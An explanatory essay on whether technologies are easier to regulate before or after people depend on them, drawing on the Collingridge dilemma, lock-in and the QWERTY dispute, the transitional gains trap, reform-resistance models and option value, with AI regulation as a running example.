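# Regulating a technology before or after people depend on it

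## The question and the terms it needs

Governments restrict some technologies before anyone has used them and others only after people depend on them. States agreed in 1995 to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and the legal scholar Crootof (2015) reported in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that no state had ever used one in armed conflict. Leaded petrol stayed on sale for about a hundred years, and the campaign against it lasted almost as long, according to Sutton in *Chemistry World*.

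Contrasts like this one support a common view in technology policy that a technology is easier to restrict before revenue, users and institutions depend on it than afterwards. *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law* (2020), a law journal article, makes the general claim that influence over an emerging technology tends to decline once the technology is cheap and widely available. People now make the same argument about artificial intelligence. According to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), AI is already so widespread that strict regulation would mostly shut down its better uses, including scientific research, and leave the wasteful and malicious ones in place.

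Two cases prove very little. To judge whether the view is true, we need to define "depend" and "easier", and to know whether the technologies regulated early were otherwise like those regulated late.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The usual starting point is *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by David Collingridge, a British scholar at the University of Aston. Collingridge set out two conditions for avoiding a technology's bad effects. People must know that the technology has or will have these effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. The two conditions rarely hold at the same time, which creates a problem of information early on and a problem of power later. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes the central passage: early on, when a technology can be controlled, "not enough can be known about its harmful social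 consequences" to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

Collingridge's example was the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and uses, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in the petrol. Today the effects are well known but hard to change.

The power half rests on what Collingridge called entrenchment. As a technology spreads, other technologies come to rely on it, so changing it means changing many of them too. Later writers have put other obstacles under the same heading. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, stresses the constituencies that form around a technology and want it to continue. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) adds users, who have grown used to the technology and built social practices around it. A government might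 well face one of these obstacles without the others.

Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable, as Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, though writers often cite it as proof that control must fail. Much of the 1980 book concerns ways around it. Collingridge thought nobody could foresee the future of a young technology, and so gave up on the information half of the dilemma and worked on the power half. The advice was to favour decisions that are easy to correct, where people can find a mistake quickly and undo its modest damage at little expense. Genus and Stirling (2018) describe this advice in more detail in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a mistaken decision. When nobody can know that cost beforehand, an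 option with low fixed costs is safer, because less money is lost if it turns out to be wrong. For the same reason, a system of many small units is easier to change than one with a few very large ones.

Collingridge admitted that the flexibility this advice calls for is generally expensive. Croy adds that if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either, so a planner who wanted to take the most correctable path could not have identified it. Following the advice therefore requires some ability to predict, which Collingridge denied that anyone has. Croy replies that most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Croy's example is the electric car. In 1990 nobody could predict all the effects of its widespread use, but people could forecast them far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast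 those of the motor car.

Collingridge's test for decisions made in partial ignorance seems right, but it also applies to early rules. By that test, a good early rule is one that legislators can easily undo, whereas people who call for early action often hope to bind a technology for good. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out. Only the first, keeping the rules flexible enough to follow the evidence, fits Collingridge's approach; the second is to try harder to predict the possible futures at the start.

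The record since 1980 is also evidence against the strongest reading of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, mainly in the United States, and finds that the tension is real but does not prevent control. Control tends to lag and then catch up. Industrial countries, for example, put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Advocates of control often lose at first, but as the activity grows, its harms become harder to deny and engineers show that the remedy is affordable. Growth in use can therefore help a regulator as well as hinder one. Collingridge regarded civil nuclear power as the clearest case of the dilemma, yet the article counts it as a success of risk management, with one large commercial reactor failure in the United States (Three Mile Island, in 1979) and no projected deaths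 from the radiation. However, entrenchment is mainly an obstacle to replacing a technology, which is a different task from running it safely.

Sometimes the information half fails instead. With leaded petrol, for example, knowledge of the harm was available early but was not enough. The European Environment Agency's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* records the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson's warning to a conference that lead was as serious a menace to public health as infectious disease.

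### Three kinds of dependence

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, remark that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. Dependence is a better dividing line than years since invention, because some technologies spread in months and others sit unused for decades. Dependence exists when a government restriction on the technology would reduce firms' revenue or disrupt users' habits or institutions' routines. An early constraint is a rule or binding promise adopted before substantial dependence exists, and a late restriction is a rule adopted after. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) similarly lists market dominance, infrastructure and institutional routines among the things that make a path hard to reverse.

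Revenue dependence is the simplest to measure. An analyst can calculate the share of a firm's sales that comes from the product and the amount the firm has invested in plant with no other use. A conglomerate and a specialist may sell the same quantity of a chemical, but a ban would put the specialist out of business and only reduce the conglomerate's revenue.

How much people use a product is a poor measure of how much they depend on it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, identifies dependence by what happens when the AI is unavailable. Under its guidelines, someone who consults a chatbot constantly but functions normally without it is not dependent. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults' own sense of being dependent, found that dependence was associated with how often they turned to a chatbot but not with how long they stayed in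 a single session. The two studies do not quite agree, since frequency is a form of use. Frequency is probably best treated as a stand-in for dependence, since it is easy to collect but liable to include habits that people could readily drop. Outages and sudden price rises make better tests, because researchers can observe what users do and what they have to spend or give up to replace the product (their switching cost).

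Institutional dependence is harder to see from outside. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the example of medical departments that reduce human oversight as they restructure their workflows around an AI system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how this can leave an organisation with the legal authority and physical access to stop a system, but no workable alternative to it. The same paper lists what would make stopping easier: independent fallback systems, staff who still have the expertise, and tested transition procedures. An auditor could check for each of these, or time how long a department takes to return to its old way of working. For a whole sector, *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) proposes mapping which AI systems feed into which decisions, and measuring how concentrated the suppliers are, how tightly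 the parts are coupled and where the bottlenecks lie.

One kind of dependence can exist without the others. The maker of a food dye may get all its revenue from a product whose buyers would hardly notice a substitute, and a hospital may rely on free software that earns nobody any revenue. The three kinds can also arrive in different years, so the same rule may come after users depend on a technology but before institutions do. Dependence also comes in degrees, with no natural point at which it becomes "substantial", so anyone who sorts rules into early and late has to judge where to draw the line.

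### Five meanings of "easier"

People who call early rules easier may have any of five things in mind:

- The chance of adoption: how likely a legislature, regulator or company is to adopt the rule at all.
- Strictness: how far the rule changes what people would have done without it.
- Durability: how long the rule lasts before someone repeals it, weakens it or stops enforcing it.
- The cost of compliance: what firms, users and governments must spend or forgo in order to obey.
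- Fit: how closely the rule hits the thing that does the harm, and how much else it hits along the way.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act was adopted early and was strict, at least on paper, but it fit the technology badly. Congress passed it in 1984, in the early days of networked computing, and it carried prison terms. Read literally, the act made people liable to jail for sharing a password with a spouse or visiting non-work websites from an office computer, according to Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026). The drafters could hardly have considered the second case, because the World Wide Web did not exist in 1984. Their inability to foresee it is an example of the information half of Collingridge's dilemma.

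A rule can also be an odd fit for its technology from the start. The ban on blinding lasers has lasted, but it permits lasers that incinerate their targets. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* cites this anomaly as a reason to doubt bans on a single named technology.

The measures may conflict. Low compliance costs are the most plausible advantage of acting early, since companies have not yet built factories they would have to close. But *Challenges in Regulating Lethal Autonomous Weapons Under International Law*, the same article that describes influence as declining with time, also observes that international action before wide adoption has been the exception. If so, early rules are cheap to obey but rare, perhaps because few legislators act on a harm that nobody has suffered yet. Compliance costs also have to include lost benefits. One cost of acting too soon, according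 to Chesterman, was that the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a 2001 moratorium. Such losses are easy to miss, since the people who would have gained from the research do not know that they would have.

### Selection effects and the kinds of evidence

A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the cases being compared differed from the start in ways that affect the outcome. A hospital that takes the sickest patients will have more deaths than one that turns them away, even if its doctors are just as good. Similarly, if early bans turn out to last longer than late ones, the timing may be the reason, or governments may ban early only the technologies that few people want.

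Weapons bans illustrate the problem. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* offered the laser ban as a model for banning autonomous weapons before armies field them. In reply, Crootof combined a historical study of weapons bans with a similar one by Sean Watts, and listed a dozen traits that make a ban more likely to succeed. Four of these are that the weapon is ineffective, that other means exist to the same military end, that people understand the weapon's effects well, and that no state has yet integrated it into its armed forces. Only the last is about dependence. If the four tend to occur together, we cannot tell from a list of successful early bans which of them made the bans succeed. By Crootof's count, only one of the dozen traits, public campaigning, favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

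The same difficulty appears outside the military. The successes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* fall mostly into three types: risks whose physical causes scientists already understood, systems such as aviation that build precaution into equipment and routine, and risks that come from research itself. The hard cases include technological capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. General-purpose AI looks much more like the hard cases, so regulators' success with exhaust fumes is weak evidence about whether they can regulate AI.

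Selection can also make early rules look worse than they are, because legislators may act first on the technologies that frighten them most, and those may be the hardest to control. Failed attempts are also poorly documented, since few historians write about a bill that died before the product reached the market.

The selection problem does not arise in a formal model, because the modeller sets every condition. A model can show which assumptions favour acting early and which favour waiting and keeping a choice open, but not how often those assumptions hold. Laboratory experiments on status quo bias, the preference for an existing state of affairs beyond what its merits explain, can avoid the selection problem by randomly assigning what each participant starts out with. But they do not show whether a parliament, or a company with billions at stake, behaves like a volunteer in an hour-long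 study.

Natural experiments come closest to a fair test of real rules. In these, something unrelated to the technology's merits, such as a border or an accident of timing, decides who gets the rule and when. However, a clean result about one product in one place may not apply to another. Regulatory records are useful where a law exempts existing plants or products, which lawyers call grandfathering. Researchers can then compare old and new versions of the same technology. The exemption directly measures what legislators conceded to the incumbents, but it doesn't show whether they yielded to lobbying or simply accepted that refitting an old plant costs more than designing a new one.

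Case histories show the order of events and who pushed for or blocked a rule, but they are the evidence most prone to selection bias. Company promises let researchers compare a firm with itself, which the other evidence mostly does not, because the same company may make a promise when it has little revenue and have to honour it when it has a great deal. However, there are few such companies, and a promise that a board can withdraw on its own authority is weaker than a law. AI laws bear on the question most directly but have had the least time to show results. Researchers can already compare how strict these laws are and who won exemptions, but will need years to observe how long they last.

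## Theory: how dependence makes restriction harder

Economists and political scientists have described several ways dependence could make a technology harder to restrict. Each explanation relies on assumptions that fit some technologies better than others, and each leads to a testable prediction. Some also apply to rules, so an early restriction may become as hard to remove as the technology it restricts.

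### Increasing returns and lock-in

Many technologies improve as more people use them. Engineers learn from the machines already in service, and repairers, teachers and suppliers adapt to the popular design. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) modeled two such technologies competing to replace an old one.

In the model, each person keeps the old machine until it wears out, then chooses technology A or technology B and stays with it. Half the population prefers A and half prefers B, and people choose in random order. A technology's payoff also rises with the number of people who have already chosen it. Suppose people who prefer A get 10 from A and 8 from B, people who prefer B get the reverse, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. At first everyone follows their own taste,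 so A's lead over B rises and falls at random. But once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everybody chooses A from then on. Arthur showed that one technology is certain to take over the market eventually, although nobody can tell beforehand which one.

The model implies that the more people have adopted a technology, the larger the tax needed to steer people away from it. A tax of 0.2 on A is enough to send the second group back to B when A is 21 adopters ahead, but the tax has to exceed 98 when A is 1,000 ahead. Arthur concluded that small taxes and subsidies stop working after lock-in, but that a large enough subsidy can shift the whole market and drive out the leading technology.

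Arthur thought the petrol car might be a real case. Petrol seems to have gained its decisive edge in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were temporarily better than steam cars. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol cars and built them in quantity. A 1970 NASA study concluded that a steam car engine could weigh about the same as a conventional one and cost no more in fuel. If Arthur is right, a modest subsidy for steam in 1897 might have changed what people drove, but nobody at the time had a reason to offer one.

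These results depend on returns that keep rising. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first, and in such cases small taxes continue to have an effect. If the benefits of learning run out, two technologies can share a market indefinitely. The model also leaves out people's forecasts of what others will choose. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) added that rational expectations can strengthen lock-in.

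Like Collingridge's entrenchment, lock-in mainly makes a technology hard to replace, so it is a weak reason to expect trouble with safety rules for the dominant product and a better reason to expect small taxes to fail and bans to be expensive. A ban makes everyone switch at once, so no one has to worry that others will stay behind, but people still have to pay to switch.

### The QWERTY dispute

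The standard example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys around 1870 to stop the typebars from jamming. For years almost nobody depended on it. The United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival makers were soon selling machines that had no typebars to jam.

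In David's account, QWERTY became the standard because of touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and was first taught on that layout. Employers then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that most machines had. Because manufacturers could change a keyboard at little cost while typists could not easily relearn one, the main rival makers began to offer QWERTY between 1895 and 1905. David drew from this three conditions for lock-in: the parts of a system (here machines and skills) have to match, costs fall as the system spreads, and people cannot easily recover what they have invested in it.

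David also called QWERTY the "wrong system". His evidence was a wartime US Navy experiment with a layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. According to the Navy, retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their 1996 article in *Reason*, *Typing Errors*, goes through the Navy study in detail. The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's layout and gave 18 others further training on QWERTY. It measured the Dvorak group's progress by comparing the first test with the last, but for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Even without averaging the last four tests, averaging the first four cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his layout, was the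 Navy's leading expert on such studies and reportedly ran this one.

In the 1950s the US General Services Administration, which buys equipment for the federal government, commissioned a more careful test from Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University. Ten typists practiced on Dvorak's layout for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to get back to their old speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster.

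Liebowitz and Margolis seem to have the stronger case about QWERTY's quality, though the argument continues. Neil Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, ran simple probability tests and took the results as strong support for David and Arthur. But Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, blame David's article for leaving many people with two important misconceptions. Laboratory evidence also favours the sceptics. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Hossain and Morgan looked in 2009 for experimental markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none.

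But dependence can make restriction harder even if QWERTY is an excellent keyboard. Strong's typists needed about a hundred hours of retraining on Dvorak to regain their old speed. In two later studies that Reason cites against Dvorak, typists at Western Electric were only 2.6 percent faster after 104 hours, and typists at Oregon State University had still not quite regained their old speed after 100. This retraining is a switching cost, and a government that banned QWERTY would impose it on every typist, whichever layout was better. These studies are the best evidence against David's claim of inefficiency, but they are also good evidence that habits are hard to change.

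Liebowitz and Margolis set a strict test for calling a lock-in inefficient in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*. Someone must have known of a better path that was feasible, at the time or later, and people must have failed to take it. A choice that turned out badly for reasons nobody could have known does not qualify, so Collingridge's motor car would not count as an inefficient lock-in. That may be a fair judgment of the market in 1908, but it does not help a regulator who has to deal with millions of cars decades later.

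They also doubt that a bad lock-in would last, because the owner of a better technology can subsidise its first users and recover the money from later ones. Their main case is the video recorder. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA launched a machine in the rival VHS format in summer 1977, and VHS, which could record for longer, was outselling Betamax within months. Few households owned a recorder yet, so most buyers had nothing to give up by choosing VHS. The case is evidence against the idea that an early lead is enough for lock-in, but it hardly tests what happens once people depend on a product.

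The owner's profit motive also helps only with faults that buyers care about. Leaded petrol mostly harms people other than the driver who buys it, so a firm with a safer fuel can't count on drivers to pay extra for it. Harm to outsiders is one of the main reasons to regulate, and in those cases the market is least likely to end lock-in on its own.

### Concentrated losers and loyal users

A restriction can benefit society as a whole and still fail politically. Suppose a rule would cost one company $50 million a year and save ten million people $10 each. The public would gain twice what the company lost. But the company could sensibly spend millions on lawyers and lobbyists to fight the rule, while a citizen who spent an afternoon writing to legislators would lose time worth more than the rule would save them. Each citizen would also get the $10 without helping, so most would leave the work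 to others. The economist Mancur Olson made this free-rider problem famous in the 1960s. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, list it among the usual explanations for why governments fail to adopt policies that economists consider efficient.

In this theory, dependence makes restriction harder because it creates identifiable firms that would lose from a rule and have the money to fight it. Before a product exists, its future makers may not know they will make it, and they have no revenue from it to spend on a campaign. Once it sells, each maker has a specific sum at stake. Opposition should therefore grow with revenue from the product, and should be stronger when a few firms earn most of it. A large industry that put up little resistance to a costly rule would count against the theory, unless some of its members sold the substitute.

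However, the theory does not always support early rules. A new technology often threatens an older industry, which is then the concentrated interest. Firms in that industry can press for restrictions on the technology before it has any customers to object. Such restrictions would be easy to pass whether or not the technology was dangerous.

Large, scattered groups also win sometimes. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, who sorted regulations by whether their costs and benefits fell on few people or many, thought such groups usually needed a skilled campaigner, often helped by a scandal. A scandal requires victims, and a technology that nobody uses has none, so growth in use can also help a regulator.

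Olson expects the public to fail to organise, but the users of some technology companies organise against the regulator. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?*, Culpepper and Thelen (2020) use the term "platform power" for the influence this gives very large companies through which many consumers get goods, services and information. In their view, policymakers defer to these companies mainly because loyal consumers may punish a politician for interfering with a service they use every day, and less because of lobbying, campaign donations or threats to withdraw investment.

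A platform can also reach these consumers at almost no cost, since they already use its services. *Uber wants to limit its drivers’ rights in California*, a Good Authority interview with Thelen, gives two examples. Uber turned to its users in a fight over drivers' rights, and Google used its own services to lobby Australians against a law that would make it pay for news. Australia still passed its law in 2021, with concessions to the platforms, so loyal users do not guarantee that a platform will win.

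Platform power should work better against rules that users would notice, such as bans or rules that raise prices, than against rules they would not, such as record-keeping requirements. If platforms defeated both kinds equally often, ordinary lobbying would better explain their success. A company with modest revenue and many devoted users may be harder to restrict than a profitable but little-known supplier of industrial chemicals.

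### The transitional gains trap

Firms sometimes fight to keep a privilege that no longer seems to make them any money. *The Transitional Gains Trap* (Tullock, 1975) explains this by looking at who gained when the privilege began. Suppose a city limits the number of taxi licences, and each licence brings in $10,000 a year more than its holder could earn without one. If investors expect a return of 5 percent, the licence will sell for $200,000, because 5 percent of $200,000 is $10,000. The first holder, who got it free, can sell it and keep the whole gain. The buyer earns 5 percent, the same as the money would have earned elsewhere. If the city then abolishes the limit, the buyer loses $200,000 despite never having made an unusual profit.

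New York's taxi licences, known as medallions, show how large these sums can get. Their value rose by more than 2,700 percent between 1975 and 2013, according to the Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, and one sold for $1.26 million. In *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, the economist John Kay (2004) argued that governments can abandon most bad economic policies but can rarely undo restrictive licensing. He thought it was too late to deregulate New York's taxis.

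That was roughly right about repeal, but medallion prices still collapsed after 2014, as ride-hailing apps brought in thousands of cars that needed no medallion. The trap makes it hard for a government to take a privilege away, but a competitor can still make the privilege worthless.

*Transitional Gains and Transfers* (Tullock, 1986) extended the idea to benefits that nobody can sell. The first graduates of South Carolina's state university gained because degrees were scarce. More students then enrolled, until a degree was worth no more to the typical student than going straight to work. By that point the university cost the state money without benefiting its students on average, but closing it would have hurt everyone halfway through a course. Users of a free online service could be in a similar position once they have arranged their work around it.

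The same arithmetic applies to company shares, whose price reflects the profits that investors expect. Suppose an AI company would earn $10 billion a year under light regulation and $8 billion under a strict rule. If investors require a 5 percent annual return, the company is worth $200 billion under light regulation and $160 billion under the strict rule. Investors who are sure that regulation will stay light pay $200 billion, and lose $40 billion if they are wrong. Investors who see a one-in-four chance of the strict rule pay $190 billion, and lose $30 billion if it comes. The loss falls on whoever holds the shares at the time, including employees and pension savers who bought long after the founders made their fortunes.

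A credible warning therefore has some of the same effect as an early rule. If a government announces that a strict rule will follow once a product reaches a certain scale, and investors believe it, the share price never includes the profits that the rule would remove, so later buyers have less to lose from it. Such a warning is hard to make credible because investors know that a future government will face all the pressures described above.

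Shareholders should resist a restriction less strongly than taxi drivers do. A taxi driver may have borrowed heavily to buy a single licence, whereas many shareholders own small pieces of hundreds of companies, some of which might gain from the rule. Tullock's theory predicts that resistance will depend on the price that current owners paid, even when their returns are ordinary. *The transitional gains trap* (Carden and Moore, 2025) still uses the theory to explain why people fight to keep privileges that earn them only a competitive return. It would count against the theory if recent buyers with a great deal to lose were no more hostile to a restriction than owners who had paid almost nothing.

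### Voters who reject a reform they would keep

Everyone in the previous example knows what they would lose. Fernandez and Rodrik showed that a reform can also fail because people do not know whether they would lose, even if they are rational, indifferent to risk and free of status quo bias.

Suppose 100 people vote on whether to restrict a product. Forty know that they would gain 1 each, perhaps because they live next to the factory. The other 60 use the product, and none of them can tell how well they would manage with the substitute. They know only that 15 of the 60 would gain 1 and 45 would lose 1. Each therefore expects to lose 0.5, since (15 − 45) ÷ 60 = −0.5. All 60 vote no, and the restriction fails. If the government had imposed it anyway, 55 people (the 40 and the 15) would have been better off and would have voted to keep it.

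Voters can also make the opposite mistake and pass a reform that leaves most of them worse off. But they then find out who has lost, and can repeal it at the next vote. When voters reject a reform, they don't find out who would have gained, so they have no reason to decide differently next time. Fernandez and Rodrik argued that this asymmetry favours existing policy.

The model's original examples come from trade policy. In Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, authoritarian governments opened their economies to trade despite opposition from business, which later became the new policy's strongest defender. This fits the model, but a few successful reforms cannot show how often governments impose reforms that stay unpopular.

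The bias is less general than it looks. In *Resistance to Reform*, a 2004 comment on the model, Ciccone found that uncertainty can also produce lasting reforms that well-informed voters would have blocked. In the full version of Fernandez and Rodrik's model, workers must pay a fee to find out how much it would cost them to change industry. Some pay it, move, and then vote to keep the reform because they can't get the fee back. They would have voted against the reform if they had known the whole cost at the start. The example with 100 voters avoids this objection only because nobody in it can adapt.

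The model's implications for timing depend on who is uncertain. Most new technologies reach the market without a vote, so a restriction departs from the status quo whether it comes early or late. But Ciccone also points out that when all voters know only the overall distribution of gains and losses, they pass a reform exactly when its total gains exceed its total losses. Suppose the 100 people vote before the factory has a site and before anyone uses the product. Each then has a 55 percent chance of gaining 1 and a 45 percent chance of losing 1. Each therefore expects to gain 0.1, and the same restriction passes unanimously.

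This is probably the best theoretical argument for acting early, because it does not depend on companies being weak or voters being careless. But it does require Fernandez and Rodrik's assumption that everyone knows the reform's overall effect and is unsure only about their own share. With a young technology, the overall effect is usually what people are most unsure about, as Collingridge said.

The model can be tested where governments impose restrictions that the public opposed. Support should rise afterwards, but only among the people who turn out to have gained. The 45 losers, who expected to lose 0.5 but lost 1, should object more strongly than before. If they also become more supportive, people may simply be getting used to whatever rule is in force.

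### Rules create defenders too

The political scientist Paul Pierson and others call a policy's effect on later politics "policy feedback". People adjust their lives to a policy and then have a reason to defend it. In a version of the argument that Ciccone credits to the economists Stephen Coate and Stephen Morris, people act to benefit from a new policy, and these actions create political pressure to keep it. The reasoning applies both to rules that permit a technology and to rules that restrict it.

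Taxi licensing restricts licence holders, but they came to defend it because they had the most to lose from its repeal. Its original purpose was at least partly to protect passengers, who get into a stranger's car without knowing what a fair price would be. According to Kay, such rules tend to spread from keeping out criminals to keeping out competitors.

Administrative routines can protect a rule as well. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the ‘Carriers of History’?*, likened the information channels and codes an organisation needs to long-lasting physical capital. An agency that has trained inspectors and taught companies how to file reports has made an investment of this kind, and so have the companies. A replacement rule would have to be enough of an improvement to justify making all of these investments again.

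Some early constraints should therefore last longer than others. A rule that gives somebody a valuable position, such as a licensed operator or the maker of an approved substitute, should be harder to repeal than a plain prohibition whose benefits are spread thinly across many people. The ban on blinding lasers fits this prediction poorly because it has lasted even though no industry profits from it, but weak demand for the weapon may be enough to explain that.

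Early permission works the same way and may work faster, since a popular product can gain millions of users while a legislature is holding hearings. Even a temporary exemption can attract investors who will later ask the government to extend it.

Support for a reform also depends on whether people expect it to last. In Ciccone's analysis of the trade model, workers are more likely to change industry if they believe that a reform is permanent, and those who move are more likely to support it at the second vote. Believing that a reform is temporary therefore makes it less likely to last. An adaptive rule, which has a built-in review, trigger or expiry date, has a similar weakness. Companies that expect the rule to lapse will put off investing in compliance and then have little reason to defend it when it comes up for renewal.

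## Theory: when it pays to wait

Even if a technology becomes harder to restrict every year, a government may still do better to wait. An early ban can deprive people of something valuable, and the government will know more next year. Economists have worked out how to value that knowledge, and a government can weigh that value against the drawbacks of letting dependence grow.

### Option value

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until people know more. Arrow and Fisher introduced the idea in the economics of conservation in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in a separate article that year. They considered whether to develop a piece of land when development is permanent and nobody yet knows what the land is worth in its natural state.

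The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the reasoning with a forest that could become farmland. In a version with simpler numbers, farming is worth 100 in each of two periods, so clearing the forest now is worth 200. The intact forest is worth 20 in the first period. In the second it will be worth either 300, perhaps because its plants yield a drug, or 40, with equal odds. Committing to preserve it permanently is worth 20 + 170 = 190 on average, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend clearing it. But the government can also leave the forest alone for one period and then decide. It gets 20 in the first period, then keeps the forest if it turns out to be worth 300 and otherwise clears it and gets 100. Waiting is worth 20 + 200 = 220 on average, more than either commitment.

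Waiting pays because the government can act on what it learns. Let V be the forest's value in the second period and D the value of farming then. A government that waits gets the average of whichever is larger, E[max(V, D)], which is 200 here. A government that preserves the forest now but must fix its second-period choice in advance gets the larger of the two averages, max(E[V], D), which is 170. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) showed that the first figure can never be smaller than the second, even if nobody dislikes risk.

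Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies deciding whether to build a factory. *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (1997) lists three conditions that together make waiting valuable: future profits are uncertain, the company cannot get all its money back if it changes its mind, and it can delay the decision. Under these conditions, a factory's expected return has to be more than just positive, because building it gives up the option to wait.

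Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguished the two versions of option value, which Fisher had argued are equivalent. Arrow and Fisher's version measures what learning is worth if the forest stays, which is 200 − 170 = 30 in the example. Dixit and Pindyck's measures the net gain from keeping the forest when learning is possible, which is 220 − 200 = 20. A government choosing between clearing and waiting needs the second figure, because it would lose 20 by clearing the forest today.

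The OECD points out that waiting gains nothing if we will never learn more. Few studies estimate how much option value matters in practice, and their results disagree. A study of Costa Rican forests cited by the OECD found that it mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents valued the chance to learn more for a year at over three-quarters of what they would pay for the improvement.

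### Irreversibility on both sides

Option value is an argument for restraint in the forest case because waiting means holding off on a new project, but a regulator who waits is usually letting an activity continue. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* applies Dixit and Pindyck's reasoning to regulation, on the grounds that rules are hard to reverse and rarely removed. This implies that legislators should hesitate before they regulate, whereas Arrow and Fisher's argument implies that they should hesitate before they permit anything permanent.

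Both arguments can apply to the same technology. Its harms and people's dependence on it may both be permanent. But a society that bans a technology can also lose it permanently, if the engineers move to other fields and a rival product gains the increasing returns that Arthur described. The ban may also become permanent once somebody profits from it.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, put the two kinds of irreversibility into one calculation. A policy would end emissions of 300,000 tons a year at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton of accumulated pollutant now causes $20 of damage a year. In ten years people will learn whether each ton will cause $10 or $30 of damage a year from then on, with equal odds. The pollutant decays at 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. Under a standard cost-benefit analysis, adopting the policy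 now yields a net gain of $0.5 billion. But waiting ten years, and then adopting it only if the damage proves high, would gain $0.087 billion more.

Modest changes to the assumptions reverse the answer. If the pollutant decays at 1 percent a year, more of the damage lasts, and acting now is better by $0.162 billion. Acting now is also better, by $0.098 billion, if the government can cancel the policy after ten years and recover 90 percent of its cost. The right to cancel has no value if the government would recover less than 62.5 percent, because it would do better to keep the policy even if the damage turned out to be low. By Pindyck's formula, the government must recover about 75 percent for acting now to be the better choice.

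Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive in this model. If the damage will turn out to be $0 or $40, the average is still $20, but the advantage of waiting rises from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion. The government will adopt the policy in the bad case whether or not it waits, so only its regret in the good case affects the timing. A frightening worst case is therefore a reason to act early only if it also raises the average, though people often treat it as a reason by itself.

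That result holds only if the government can adopt the same policy at the same cost ten years later, and dependence may prevent that. In Pindyck's main example, if dependence raised the later cost by about 13 percent, from $2 billion to $2.26 billion, acting now would be better. Dixit and Pindyck describe the same effect for companies, which value the option to wait because they can still invest later at a reasonable price. If that price rises fast enough, the option is worth nothing and the company should apply the ordinary test today.

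Theory alone cannot settle whether irreversibility favours early rules. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, reports Charles Kolstad's finding that when pollution is permanent and the policy's costs are all recoverable, the prospect of learning more is a reason to pollute less now. If some of the costs are unrecoverable, that prospect could be a reason to pollute either less or more now.

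### A threshold for early action

A simpler example shows how large the switching cost has to be. A government can ban a new technology now, or wait one period, learn whether it is harmful, and ban it then if it is. The technology is harmful with probability p. If it is harmful, waiting costs H in early harm plus S in switching cost, because people have come to depend on it. If it is harmless, an early ban costs B in lost benefit. The government should act early when

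p(H + S) > (1 − p)B.

Suppose p = 0.2, H = 10 and B = 8. The expected loss from an early ban is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4. If nobody came to depend on the technology, the expected loss from waiting would be only 0.2 × 10 = 2. An early ban is better only if the switching cost S exceeds 22, more than twice the early harm H, since 0.2 × (10 + 22) = 6.4.

The threshold is very sensitive to p, falling from 62 when p = 0.1 to about 9 when p = 0.3. Two people who agree about how dependence works could still disagree about an early ban because one thinks the technology is three times as likely to be harmful as the other does. With a new technology, both may have little evidence for their estimates.

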